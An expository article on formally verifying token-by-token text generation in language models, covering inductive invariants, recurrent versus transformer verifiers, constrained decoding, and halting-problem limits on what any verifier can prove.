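# Formal verification of token-by-token generation in language models

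## Generation as a loop, and what an invariant would prove about it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification in every possible run, including untested ones. Engineers developed its main methods for computer chips, communication protocols and ordinary programs. A language model also generates text by running in a loop. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A proof about this loop has to cover outputs of any length. The standard tool is the inductive invariant, a condition that holds when a loop starts and that every step preserves. Researchers have used inductive invariants to verify conventional software for decades, but have obtained almost no guarantees from them for text generation by transformers, the type of network behind nearly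 all large language models.

Any such guarantee is relative to its specification. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003), a survey of one widely used verification method, remarks that there is no such thing as a correct system. We can only check a system against a specification, which may not capture what its author meant.

### One step of generation

A language model handles text in tokens, which are units such as a word, a punctuation mark or a symbol. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that it can produce. At each step the network reads the context, which consists of the user's prompt and the prefix (the sequence of tokens generated so far), and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If s(v) is the score of token v, then

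p(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σ exp(s(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u and T is a setting called the temperature. A decoding rule then selects one token. As *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the rest of the cycle, the program appends the token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the transformer, until the selection falls on a designated stop token. This is autoregressive generation: the model produces text one token at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it.

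Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, illustrate decoding rules with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. Working the example through for the common rules gives these chances of selection:

| Decoding rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: always take the highest score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax sampling, T = 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
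| Softmax sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Top-k, k = 2, T = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9, T = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest scores, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities together reach p. In the example, a alone reaches only 0.705, so the group also includes b.

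Lowering the temperature shrinks the probability of token c but never brings it to zero, because the exponential function is always positive. Softmax sampling therefore has full support, meaning that every token has a probability above zero at every step. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the small probabilities of unlikely tokens add up. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed this "unreliable tail" for the incoherent text that plain sampling produced, and they introduced top-p sampling to cut it off. They found a fixed k unsuitable because in some contexts dozens of next words are reasonable and a small k makes the text bland, while in others only one or two are reasonable and a large k lets in tokens that do not belong. Practical systems often combine the two rules. According to *FlashSampling* (2026), the serving program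 vLLM applies top-k first and then top-p to the remaining tokens.

The decoding rule matters to a verifier because it determines which outputs can occur. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) examines a small transformer that lists the manufacturing operations needed to make a part. A version trained on 15% of the data got every test sequence right. But it gave more than 9% of its probability to sequences that greedy decoding never selects, so a user who switched to sampling would eventually see some of them.

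Generation stops when the decoding rule selects the end token or the output reaches a length cap. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) treats both kinds of output as complete responses. Users of commercial models can see the difference. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a response that ended naturally and one that filled the model's context window, and developers should treat the latter as truncated.

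Without a cap on length, the definition of a language model does not guarantee that the end token will appear. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-symbol example using a coin whose first toss is heads or tails with equal probability. After heads, every later toss is also heads. After tails, each step either repeats tails or ends the sequence, with probability one half each. Every run that begins with heads is endless, so finite strings carry only half of the total probability.

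### The loop as a transition system

To reason about a loop, verifiers write it as a transition system, which has a set of states, an initial state and a transition relation that specifies which states can follow each state in one step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses this definition for recurrent networks, an older design with a fixed-size memory.

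For text generation, a state is a prompt together with a prefix, which is empty in the initial state. The transition relation connects a prefix to the same prefix with one more token if the decoding rule gives that token a probability above zero. A prefix that ends with the end token has no successor. Every other prefix has exactly one successor under greedy decoding, and one for each token in the vocabulary under softmax sampling. A claim about all prompts needs an initial state for each prompt.

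Labeling each transition with its token's probability turns the system into a Markov chain, the form that Spieker and colleagues use. They point out that the chain has no cycles because each transition makes the prefix longer. One backward pass through the chain therefore gives the exact probability of reaching a particular outcome. But the usual way of checking a chip would never finish if generation had no length cap. A basic model checker collects the states reachable in one step, then in two, and so on, until a step adds nothing new, and uncapped generation adds new states at every step. Spieker and colleagues stop their search at a depth of 20 tokens.

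### Proving a fact about infinitely many steps

Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, a paper on an algorithm that searches for invariants, explains the idea with a program of three lines:

```
x, y = 1, 1
repeat any number of times:
    x, y = x + 1, y + x
```

Both updates use the old values, so the pair (x, y) runs through (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7) and so on. The claim is that y never drops below 1. Running the program can't prove this, because there is always a next step.

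An inductive invariant proves it in two checks. A condition I is an inductive invariant of a transition system if

1. I holds in the initial state (initiation), and
2. whenever I holds in a state, I also holds in every state that can follow it in one step (consecution).

Together, these two checks imply that I holds in every state the system can reach in any number of steps. For this to be useful, a third check must show that no state satisfying I is a bad state, meaning one that the specification forbids. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) calls a condition that passes all three checks a "safe inductive invariant".

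The obvious candidate for Bradley's program is the claim itself, y ≥ 1. It passes initiation but fails consecution. In the state x = −1, y = 1, the condition holds, but the next value of y is 1 + (−1) = 0. The program never reaches that state, but y ≥ 1 doesn't exclude it. Strengthening the condition to "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" fixes this. The stronger condition holds at the start. If it holds before a step, then x + 1 is at least 1 and y + x is at least 1 + 0, so it also holds afterwards. Therefore y ≥ 1 after any number of steps.

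The invariant also allows states that never occur, such as x = 0, y = 50. Allowing them makes the proof easier, because it doesn't have to describe exactly which states the program can reach. The invariant only has to be wide enough that each step of the loop preserves it and narrow enough to exclude the bad states.

The hard part is finding an invariant. In a variant of the program, Bradley changes the last line to x, y = x + y, y + x. Neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 now passes consecution on its own, but the two together do, so someone has to come up with both at once. This is easy for three lines of arithmetic, but Jacoby and colleagues note that automatically discovering an invariant that rules out the bad states is typically undecidable, which means that no algorithm succeeds in every case. Tools usually restrict the search to conditions of some fixed form.

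A verifier can instead unroll the loop, writing out k copies of its body one after another and checking the resulting loop-free program for a violation. For Bradley's program, unrolling 100 steps shows that y stays at or above 1 for those steps, but not whether it does at step 101. Biere and colleagues describe bounded model checking, which searches hardware designs for errors in this way and raises k until it finds one or the problem becomes too hard. It outperformed an older method when k was small, typically no more than 60 to 80 cycles. They acknowledge that in most realistic cases it cannot prove the absence of errors, and Bradley calls it "practically incomplete" for the same reason.

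Unrolling does amount to a full proof if it reaches a known bound beyond which no new kind of error can appear. When text generation has a length cap, the cap is such a bound, but the number of cases becomes enormous long before generation reaches it. The manufacturing model of Spieker and colleagues has a vocabulary of only 53 tokens, yet that allows about 3 × 10³⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

### Safety and liveness

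Whether an invariant can help depends on the type of requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise using finite prefixes of a run. If a run violates a safety property, it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite prefix, given the right continuation.

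"The output never prints a password" is a safety property because the violation occurs at the token that completes the password, and no later text can undo it. "The output eventually closes the JSON object" is a liveness property. JSON is a data format in which an object ends with a closing brace, and even after ten thousand tokens without that brace, it could still come next.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the output is a valid JSON object" requires that the model never generate text that makes valid JSON impossible, and also that it finish.

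A safety proof rests on an invariant, while a liveness proof needs what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, in which the prover finds a quantity that keeps decreasing as the program runs but cannot decrease forever. An invariant alone cannot prove liveness. For example, if a model opens a JSON object and then writes blank spaces forever, every prefix of its output is a valid start of a JSON object, but the object never closes. Adding a length cap turns the requirement into a safety property, because "closes the object within 1,000 tokens" is violated by any 1,000-token prefix in which the object is still open.

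The natural invariant for proving the password property is "the prefix does not contain the password". Initiation holds because the prefix starts out empty. Consecution fails when the prefix is one token short of the complete password, because softmax sampling gives the missing token a probability above zero. Every earlier token also had a probability above zero, so the model can reach that prefix and print the password, even if it almost never does. The property is therefore false, and no strengthening of the invariant can prove it.

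Under greedy or truncated decoding, the claim may well be true. A proof would then have to show that the missing token never ranks high enough to be selected after any prefix, of any length, that the model can reach. The invariant would have to describe how the network scores tokens over a context that grows at each step.

### The question and the main responses

The question is what can be proved about all outputs of a language model, however long. A mathematician might prove a property of a whole class of networks, or a verifier might prove it for one model by analysing its weights. The proof might also come from a monitor, a program that follows the output as the model produces it and decides what may come next.

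Some theorists argue that the task is impossible in general because no algorithm can decide such questions for every model. Others reply that a deployed model runs on finite hardware with a finite context, so a verifier could in principle check every case, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. A more modest approach is to measure how likely a violation is instead of proving that it can never happen. The BEAVER verifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, for example, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a specification. Another proposal is to change the architecture so that the model's memory has a fixed size, as in the recurrent networks for which invariants have worked.

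Constrained decoding leaves the network unchanged and enforces the rule from outside. In the usual procedure, described in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a separate program checks at each step which tokens would keep the output within the rule and sets the probability of all the others to zero. *AGDecode* (2026) notes that language models do not natively guarantee structural or semantic invariants, and applies constrained decoding to C programs to exclude certain kinds of undefined behaviour. A proof of the invariant can then rely on the checking program, which is small and open to inspection. Researchers disagree about whether output under such constraints always finishes, how far the constraints distort the model's own distribution, and how much they reduce accuracy.

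## Why invariants worked for recurrent networks and not for transformers

A recurrent network updates its fixed-size memory each time it reads an item of a sequence. It is therefore a loop over a fixed list of variables, like Bradley's three-line program. In 2020, Jacoby and colleagues showed how to prove facts about such a network with an inductive invariant. Their networks were small classifiers that did not generate text, but their method has the steps that a verifier would need for a language model, so it is useful for seeing where those steps fail.

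The only general method they knew of at the time was unrolling, which joins one copy of the recurrent network per step into a large feed-forward network, a type that has no memory and computes its output in a single pass. Tools for checking feed-forward networks already existed, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A hundred copies of even a modest network are therefore usually too large to check. The invariant method needs only one copy, however many steps the claim covers.

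### Replacing the memory with a bound

Jacoby and colleagues explain the method on a toy network with one input x, one hidden neuron h with a memory unit m, and one output. At each step the hidden neuron adds the input to the memory and replaces a negative result with zero:

h = max(0, m + x)

The output equals h, and h becomes the memory for the next step. The memory starts at 0, so the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The claim is that if every input lies between −3 and 3, the output stays below 16 for the first five steps.

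To prove it, they cut the loop open. They turn the memory unit into an ordinary input, and they add one more input, t, for the number of the time step. The result, which they call a snapshot network, is a feed-forward network that describes a single unspecified step. On its own it proves nothing, because the verifier could set m to 1,000 and get an output far above 16. The invariant supplies the missing restriction, m ≤ 3(t − 1), which means that the memory has grown by at most 3 in each completed step. The proof then takes three checks:

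1. **Initiation.** At t = 1 the memory is 0, and 3(t − 1) is also 0.
2. **Consecution.** Assume m ≤ 3(t − 1) at step t. The input is at most 3, so h is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. This h is the memory at step t + 1, where the invariant allows exactly 3t.
3. **The property.** The output is at most 3t, and t is at most 5, so the output never exceeds 15.

For the second and third checks, the feed-forward verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning values of x, m and t that satisfy the assumptions but not the conclusion. If there is none, the proof is complete. If there is one, the claim may still be true, because the counterexample may use a memory value that the real network never holds at that step.

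The bound in the example is exact, because five inputs of 3 produce an output of 15 and a sixth produces 18. The invariant holds forever, but it grows with time, so the property it proves is true only for five steps.

A person can guess the bound for one memory unit, but a tool has to find bounds for many. The program RnnVerify looks for bounds of the form α(t − 1). α has to rise if consecution fails, because the bound is too tight, and fall if the property check fails, because the bound is too loose. With a single memory unit, a binary search is enough.

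Bounding several units in one layer is harder because each unit feeds the others. In one example with two units, the bound 8(t − 1) on the first unit passes consecution only if the second unit is assumed to stay at 0. But the second unit can become positive, and when its bound is raised to 2(t − 1) to allow for this, the first bound no longer passes. RnnVerify therefore uses an optimisation solver to choose all the bounds in a layer together, then confirms them with the feed-forward verifier.

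### What the method proved in practice

For the main experiment, Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks of about 220 neurons each to recognise which of 20 people was speaking. They then tested robustness, meaning that the speaker with the second-highest score must not overtake the one with the highest if each of the 40 input numbers changes by at most 0.01 at every step. They tested 25 inputs on each network at every length from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 queries.

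RnnVerify finished all of them, with a median time of 5.4 seconds and a maximum of about 95 minutes. It proved robustness in 1,919 cases, or 67%. The other 931 were inconclusive, which means either the network was vulnerable or the proof needed a better invariant. In a separate test on a smaller network, RnnVerify settled a query of 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

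The success rate varied widely between networks. This table gives the number of inputs, out of 25, for which RnnVerify proved robustness:

| Memory units in the network | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 (two layers) | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 (two layers) | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
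| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The paper attributes the decline over time to the linear form of the bounds, which keep widening with t while the neurons' actual values usually do not. But for the network with eight units in one layer, the number of proofs had already fallen to two at four steps. Invariants removed most of the extra computation that long sequences require, but the networks had very little memory.

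Later researchers extended verification to richer recurrent networks, mostly without invariants. Jacoby and colleagues mention a parallel project that computed polytope-shaped invariants for networks trained on cognitive tasks. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) handled the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used design that RnnVerify did not support. Its method enclosed each recurrent update in a polyhedron and certified classifiers of speech, images and motion-sensor data.

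Two recent projects study recurrent networks that control another system. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes the set of states that the system can reach. The exact description of this set becomes more complex with every time step, so the method uses a larger set whose description has limited complexity. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines which memory contents could have arisen from past interactions and how many of them lead to a forbidden action. All of these methods assume that the memory is a fixed-length list of numbers.

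### The same steps on a transformer

A transformer has no such list. Each of its attention heads computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To process the newest token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token so far. Softmax converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) note in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* that an LSTM computes its next state from the previous one alone, whereas a decoder-only transformer, the kind that generates text, needs all the previous states.

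In practice, the program that runs the model saves the keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 64 numbers each, so each new token adds 12 × 12 × 128 = 18,432 numbers to the cache.

Turning the memory into inputs gives the snapshot of a recurrent network one extra input per memory unit, whatever the value of t. For a transformer, the number of inputs grows with t. A snapshot of GPT-2 small would have 18,432 memory inputs with one token in the cache and more than 18 million with a thousand tokens. A feed-forward verifier accepts only a network with a fixed number of inputs, and no single such network represents the transformer at an arbitrary step t.

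A condition can still cover every position in a transformer's memory, such as "all values at all positions lie between −3 and 3". Some of these conditions pass consecution. Attention takes weighted averages of values, and a weighted average of numbers between −3 and 3 also lies between −3 and 3, however many numbers there are. GPT-2 also rescales its internal vectors before each attention layer. This step, called layer normalisation, keeps every key and value within a fixed distance of zero in a context of any length. Transformers therefore have provable invariants, and these bounds don't widen over time as the bound in the toy network did.

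These bounds are too loose to be useful for checking the property. Suppose that a model produces a forbidden token only when the output of some head exceeds 2. The condition above allows a context that puts nearly all the weight on a position with value 3, so the check fails even if the real model never creates such a context. A stronger invariant would have to describe how keys relate to values and how positions relate to one another. A verifier can check its inductive step at any one context length, but a proof for unlimited lengths needs a single argument that covers them all. None of the transformer verifiers described below provides one.

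Verifying a transformer is difficult even at one fixed context length. The difficulty comes from multiplying a query by keys when both can vary. If each coordinate of each token can vary within an interval, finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens. Ataei proves that softmax does not cause this difficulty, since the basic bounds on it do not get worse as the context grows.

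The title of Zhang and colleagues' paper might suggest a way around the growing cache. They show that a program can compute attention for one query by reading the positions from left to right and keeping only two quantities. One is f, the weighted average of the values so far, and the other is g, the logarithm of the total weight so far. If position i has score s and value v, the updates are

g_new = log(exp(g) + exp(s))

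f_new = v · σ(s − g) + f · σ(g − s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

If two positions have the values 1 and 5 and the scores 0 and log 3, softmax gives them the weights 1/4 and 3/4. Their average is then 4, and the updates also give f = 4. But these scores belong to one query. The next token has its own query, which might give the same positions the weights 3/4 and 1/4, and so an average of 2. The program can't compute this new average from the stored f and g alone. It has to start again from the first position, using all the keys and values, so the rewriting does not give text generation a fixed-size state.

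It was enough for the paper's task of classifying a sentence of limited length. A one-layer sentiment classifier trained to withstand up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions was certified on 64.8% of test sentences, compared with 9.1% for an ordinarily trained model.

### Sampling leaves only a trivial invariant on the text

The growing cache is a problem with the transformer architecture. Softmax sampling creates a separate problem for any language model, including a recurrent one, because it gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability.

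The password invariant failed because of full support, and the same reasoning applies to any condition on the generated text. The condition must hold for the empty prefix and, by consecution, must still hold after the model adds any token in the vocabulary. It must therefore hold for every finite string the model can produce, so the only invariant on the text is the trivial one, which excludes nothing. The formal definition that Wadhwa and colleagues use reflects this by defining the possible responses as all strings of ordinary tokens followed by the end token.

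A bound on a recurrent model's memory could still be an invariant, since the memory might never take certain values, but it would not rule out any text. Jacoby and colleagues did not face this problem because their networks only read sequences. Their proof assumed a range of allowed inputs, and the networks' outputs were never fed back as input.

In computer arithmetic, softmax can still give a token a probability of exactly zero, because very small numbers round to zero, an effect known as underflow. In the common 32-bit number format, exp(x) rounds to zero when x is below about −104. Programs usually subtract the highest score from every score before computing softmax, so at temperature 1 a token gets zero probability if its score is more than about 104 below the highest. At temperature 2 the gap has to be twice as large. A proof that relied on underflow would have to show that the forbidden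 token's score is this far below the highest after every prefix the model can reach, and it would hold only for that temperature and number format.

The remaining options are to bound the probability of a violation, mask the forbidden tokens as constrained decoding does, or switch to greedy or truncated decoding. Masking changes the transition relation, so a useful invariant can hold. Under greedy or truncated decoding, a proof might be possible for a particular model, even though no algorithm can settle the question for every model when there is no length cap.

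### What verifiers certify for a single forward pass

Under greedy decoding, proving the inductive step means showing that, in every context the invariant allows, some other token scores higher than the forbidden one. This is a claim about one forward pass, or one run of the whole network on a given context. Transformer verifiers do prove claims about single passes, but over much smaller sets of contexts. A typical tool takes one sentence of fixed length and proves that a classifier's answer stays the same when the vector representing one word moves by a small distance.

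Most of these tools bound each network operation above and below by linear functions and pass these bounds from layer to layer. Errors arise, for example, in bounding the product of two varying numbers, which attention uses constantly. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then (x + 1)(y + 1) is never negative, so xy ≥ −x − y − 1. Similarly, xy ≥ x + y − 1. At x = y = 1, where the product is 1, the second bound is exact but the first gives −3. The reverse is true at x = y = −1. At x = y = 0, both bounds give −1, although the product is 0. Each layer starts from the previous layer's bounds, so the errors build up with depth.

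Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, credit Shi and colleagues with the first transformer verifier, published in 2020. It chose one such bound in advance and used it everywhere. DeepT (2021) ran faster but did not certify more. Huang and colleagues blend the two bounds and adjust the blend for each product by gradient descent. They tested sentiment classifiers with up to three attention layers and a hidden size of 256, mostly with one word varying. The blended bounds certified a larger distance than the 2020 method in more than 85% of cases, but the gains were modest. For the three-layer classifier of Yelp reviews, the average certified distance rose from 0.130 to 0.142. Checking one distance on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with at most 21 for the older method. Huang and colleagues did not try larger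 pretrained models because of "the limitations of current verification techniques" and a shortage of computing resources.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) also blends the two bounds and handles somewhat deeper networks. Its 1,400 tests, again with one word varying, covered ten sentiment classifiers. Eight had one to six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The improvement over the 2020 method was small with one layer, but with six layers the certified distance was up to 3.6 times as large. These networks read a whole sentence and return a label. The paper describes transformer verification as being at "a very early stage".

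Better treatment of softmax has also helped. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest bound possible when a verifier has only an interval for each attention score, and gives a fast way to compute it. The bound made it possible to certify more cases on attention models that classify small images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper also proves that any further improvement requires information about how the scores depend on one another or on the values. A useful invariant for generation would have to express the same kind of relation.

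The work closest to a text-generating model is Ataei's study of GPT-2 small, which certifies attention heads one at a time. For each of the 144 heads, the method bounds how far the head's output can move in one chosen direction when every token vector in the context shifts slightly. For shifts of up to 0.2% of a vector's length, the bound differed from the true worst case by at most 10% of the output's full range of movement in every case. For shifts of 1%, only 37% of cases were that accurate. The median time for one head rose from 22 seconds with five tokens in the context to 382 seconds with thirteen.

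Ataei leaves the step from one head to a whole network open, but measures part of the difficulty. When one token changes, part of the effect on the output of a single GPT-2 layer is nonlinear. A standard tool that bounds one operation at a time overestimated that part by about two orders of magnitude. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and generating text repeats the pass through all of them for every token.

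## The case that no general verifier of generation can exist

Today's transformer verifiers fail because their bounds are loose and they run slowly, and better tools might improve both. Some theorists argue that no tool could ever work for every model under greedy decoding without a cap on length. A transformer that writes intermediate tokens before its answer (chain of thought) can in theory carry out any computation that a computer program can. A verifier that worked for every such model would also work for every program, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such verifier exists.

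### Simulating a Turing machine one token at a time

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that hold one symbol each, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a state drawn from a finite list. At each step the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move the head. The machine stops when it enters a halting state. Every computer program has an equivalent Turing machine, though usually a much slower one.

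A transformer has no tape and cannot change a token after writing it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, get around this by making the transformer write a log of the Turing machine's steps. Each token records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the move of the head. There are finitely many combinations of these, so a finite vocabulary is enough.

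As a simplified example with one tape, take a machine that inverts every digit of a binary number and then adds one. It starts at the first digit in the state "invert" and moves right. At the blank cell after the last digit, it turns back in the state "add". On the input 01 it takes four steps:

| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Source of the symbol | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | input | (invert, 1, right) |
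| 2 | 2 | 1 | input | (invert, 0, right) |
| 3 | 3 | blank | no earlier symbol | (add, blank, left) |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | token from step 2 | (halt, 1, right) |

The tape now holds 11. At step 4 the transformer must not read cell 2 from the input, where it is 1, because the machine has overwritten it with a 0.

To write the next token, the transformer needs the machine's state, which is in the latest token, and the symbol under the head. To find that symbol, it first needs the head's position, which follows from the moves so far. For example, moving right, right and left from cell 1 leads to cell 2. Attention computes averages rather than sums, but by weighting all tokens equally it can compute the head's position h divided by the number of tokens i. Since i grows at every step, the same cell produces a different number each time.

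Merrill and Sabharwal remove the i with a device they call a layer-norm hash. The network forms the list (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and rescales it to length one, as layer normalisation does. The rescaling cancels i, so the result depends only on h. The inner product of the hashes for two cells h and k is

(hk + 1) / √((h² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which is 1 if h = k and less than 1 otherwise.

The transformer then uses the hash of the current cell as a query and compares it with the hashes of the cells that earlier tokens wrote to. The matching tokens get the highest scores, and a small extra term raises the most recent one above the rest. Attention copies the symbol from that token. If no token has written to the cell, the transformer takes the symbol from the input, or uses a blank if the cell is beyond the input. A feed-forward layer then applies the machine's table and produces the next token.

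This lookup depends on very accurate arithmetic. For cells 2 and 3, the inner product is 0.99, which is easy to tell from 1. For cells 100 and 101, it differs from 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which the common 32-bit number format rounds away.

### What each proof assumes

The constructions differ mainly in their type of attention and the precision of their numbers. Most of the proofs use hard attention because it can pick out a single position exactly. It puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, or divides it equally among tied positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in their survey of such results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that only softmax attention is widely used in practice.

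In *Attention is Turing Complete*, Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) simulated Turing machines with an encoder-decoder transformer, an older design in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. One encoder layer and three decoder layers were enough. The proof needed hard attention, exact fractions of unlimited length, and position encodings containing n, 1/n and 1/n² for position n.

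Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the idea to decoder-only transformers and reduced the precision to a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. They kept hard attention and changed the usual architecture so that a token cannot attend to itself and layer normalisation can act on a chosen part of a vector. Their theorem covers runs whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the input. Within that limit, these transformers solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

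Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) were the first to prove the result for softmax attention, in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*. They avoided having to find one exact cell by simulating a counter machine, which has no tape. It has finitely many states and a few counters that hold whole numbers, and at each step it can change the counters and test whether they are zero. Counter machines can compute everything that Turing machines can.

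In this construction, each token names the step the machine has just taken. A counter's value is its starting value plus the changes made by the steps so far, so the transformer only has to count tokens. For example, one machine checks whether a word contains an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting two. The model writes "subtract" while the number of a's minus twice the number of "subtract" tokens is positive, and "accept" when it is zero. For four a's, it writes "subtract", "subtract", "accept". For three, the count goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the model rejects the word.

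Counting alone ignores the order of the letters, and Jiang and colleagues prove that it cannot recognise palindromes. To handle arbitrary inputs, they add relative positional encodings, which adjust each attention score according to the two positions involved. They also multiply the scores by the logarithm of the input length, because softmax otherwise spreads attention too thinly over long inputs.

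*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) points out that this construction is exponentially slower than the machine it simulates. Brösamle and Eckstein's own transformers use softmax and take about as many steps as the machine. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the longest run, so each network works only up to a length chosen in advance.

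| Construction | Attention | Precision | Runs that one network can simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Unlimited | Any length |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Logarithmic in the number of tokens | Polynomial in the input length |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Proportional to the length of the simulated run | Any length |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Almost constant | Up to a preset length |

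A verifier cannot always avoid a long run by finding a shorter computation with the same answer. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, under essentially the assumptions of Merrill and Sabharwal, that for any reasonable bound r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, some problems are solvable with about r(n)^(1+ε) intermediate tokens but not with about r(n). For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 tokens but not with any constant multiple of n.

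### From the halting problem to a forbidden token

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. If a program D could, there would also be a program P that runs D on P's own code and then does the opposite of D's answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". D would be wrong about P, so D cannot exist.

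To apply this to text generation, we can take any Turing machine M and input w and build a transformer that simulates M on w, writing a reserved token, HALT, when M enters its halting state. The construction of Pérez and colleagues does this for runs of any length. If M never halts on w, the transformer writes other tokens forever. "The output never contains HALT" is a safety property, like "the model never prints a password". A verifier that could decide this property for every transformer and prompt would solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists.

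If a model ever writes HALT, running it for long enough will reveal the violation. Certifying that a model never writes HALT is harder. No verifier can be both sound, meaning that it never certifies a false statement, and complete, meaning that it eventually proves every true one. If one were both, we could solve the halting problem by running the model and the verifier side by side until either HALT appeared or the verifier proved that it never would.

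A company deploys only one model, but *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single transformer with fixed weights can run any program supplied in its prompt. The prompt contains the program followed by its input. The program uses a small instruction set for two tapes of zeros and ones, with instructions to move a head, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit under a head, or halt. The transformer executes the program by writing a log of its steps, and a computation that takes a Turing machine t steps needs on the order of t log t tokens.

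The construction assumes hard attention, exact arithmetic and greedy decoding. Generation ends when the transformer writes a stop token, and if the program never halts, neither does the transformer. So even for this one model, no algorithm can tell for every prompt whether the response will end, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

When a model samples its tokens, the question has to be about probabilities. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual comparison between language models and Turing machines a category error, because a Turing machine accepts or rejects strings while a language model assigns probabilities to them. The paper shows that language models with chain of thought can represent the same distributions as probabilistic Turing machines, which choose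 their steps at random. An ordinary Turing machine is a probabilistic one whose choices are all certain, so no algorithm can decide for every such model whether HALT appears with a probability above one half.

Nowak and colleagues replace softmax in the output layer with another function so that probabilities can be exactly zero. Under ordinary softmax sampling, it is easy to decide whether HALT can ever appear. It can, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

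### Why an invariant can exist without anyone finding it

Despite these results, every true safety property has an invariant, namely the set of all states that the loop can reach. This set contains the initial state, and any state that follows a reachable state is also reachable, so initiation and consecution both hold. Because the property is true, the set contains no bad states.

For greedy decoding from one prompt, we can easily test whether a given prefix belongs to this set by running the model for as many steps as the prefix has tokens and comparing its output with the prefix. But to use the set in a proof, we would have to show that no prefix in it, of any length, contains HALT, which is the question we started with.

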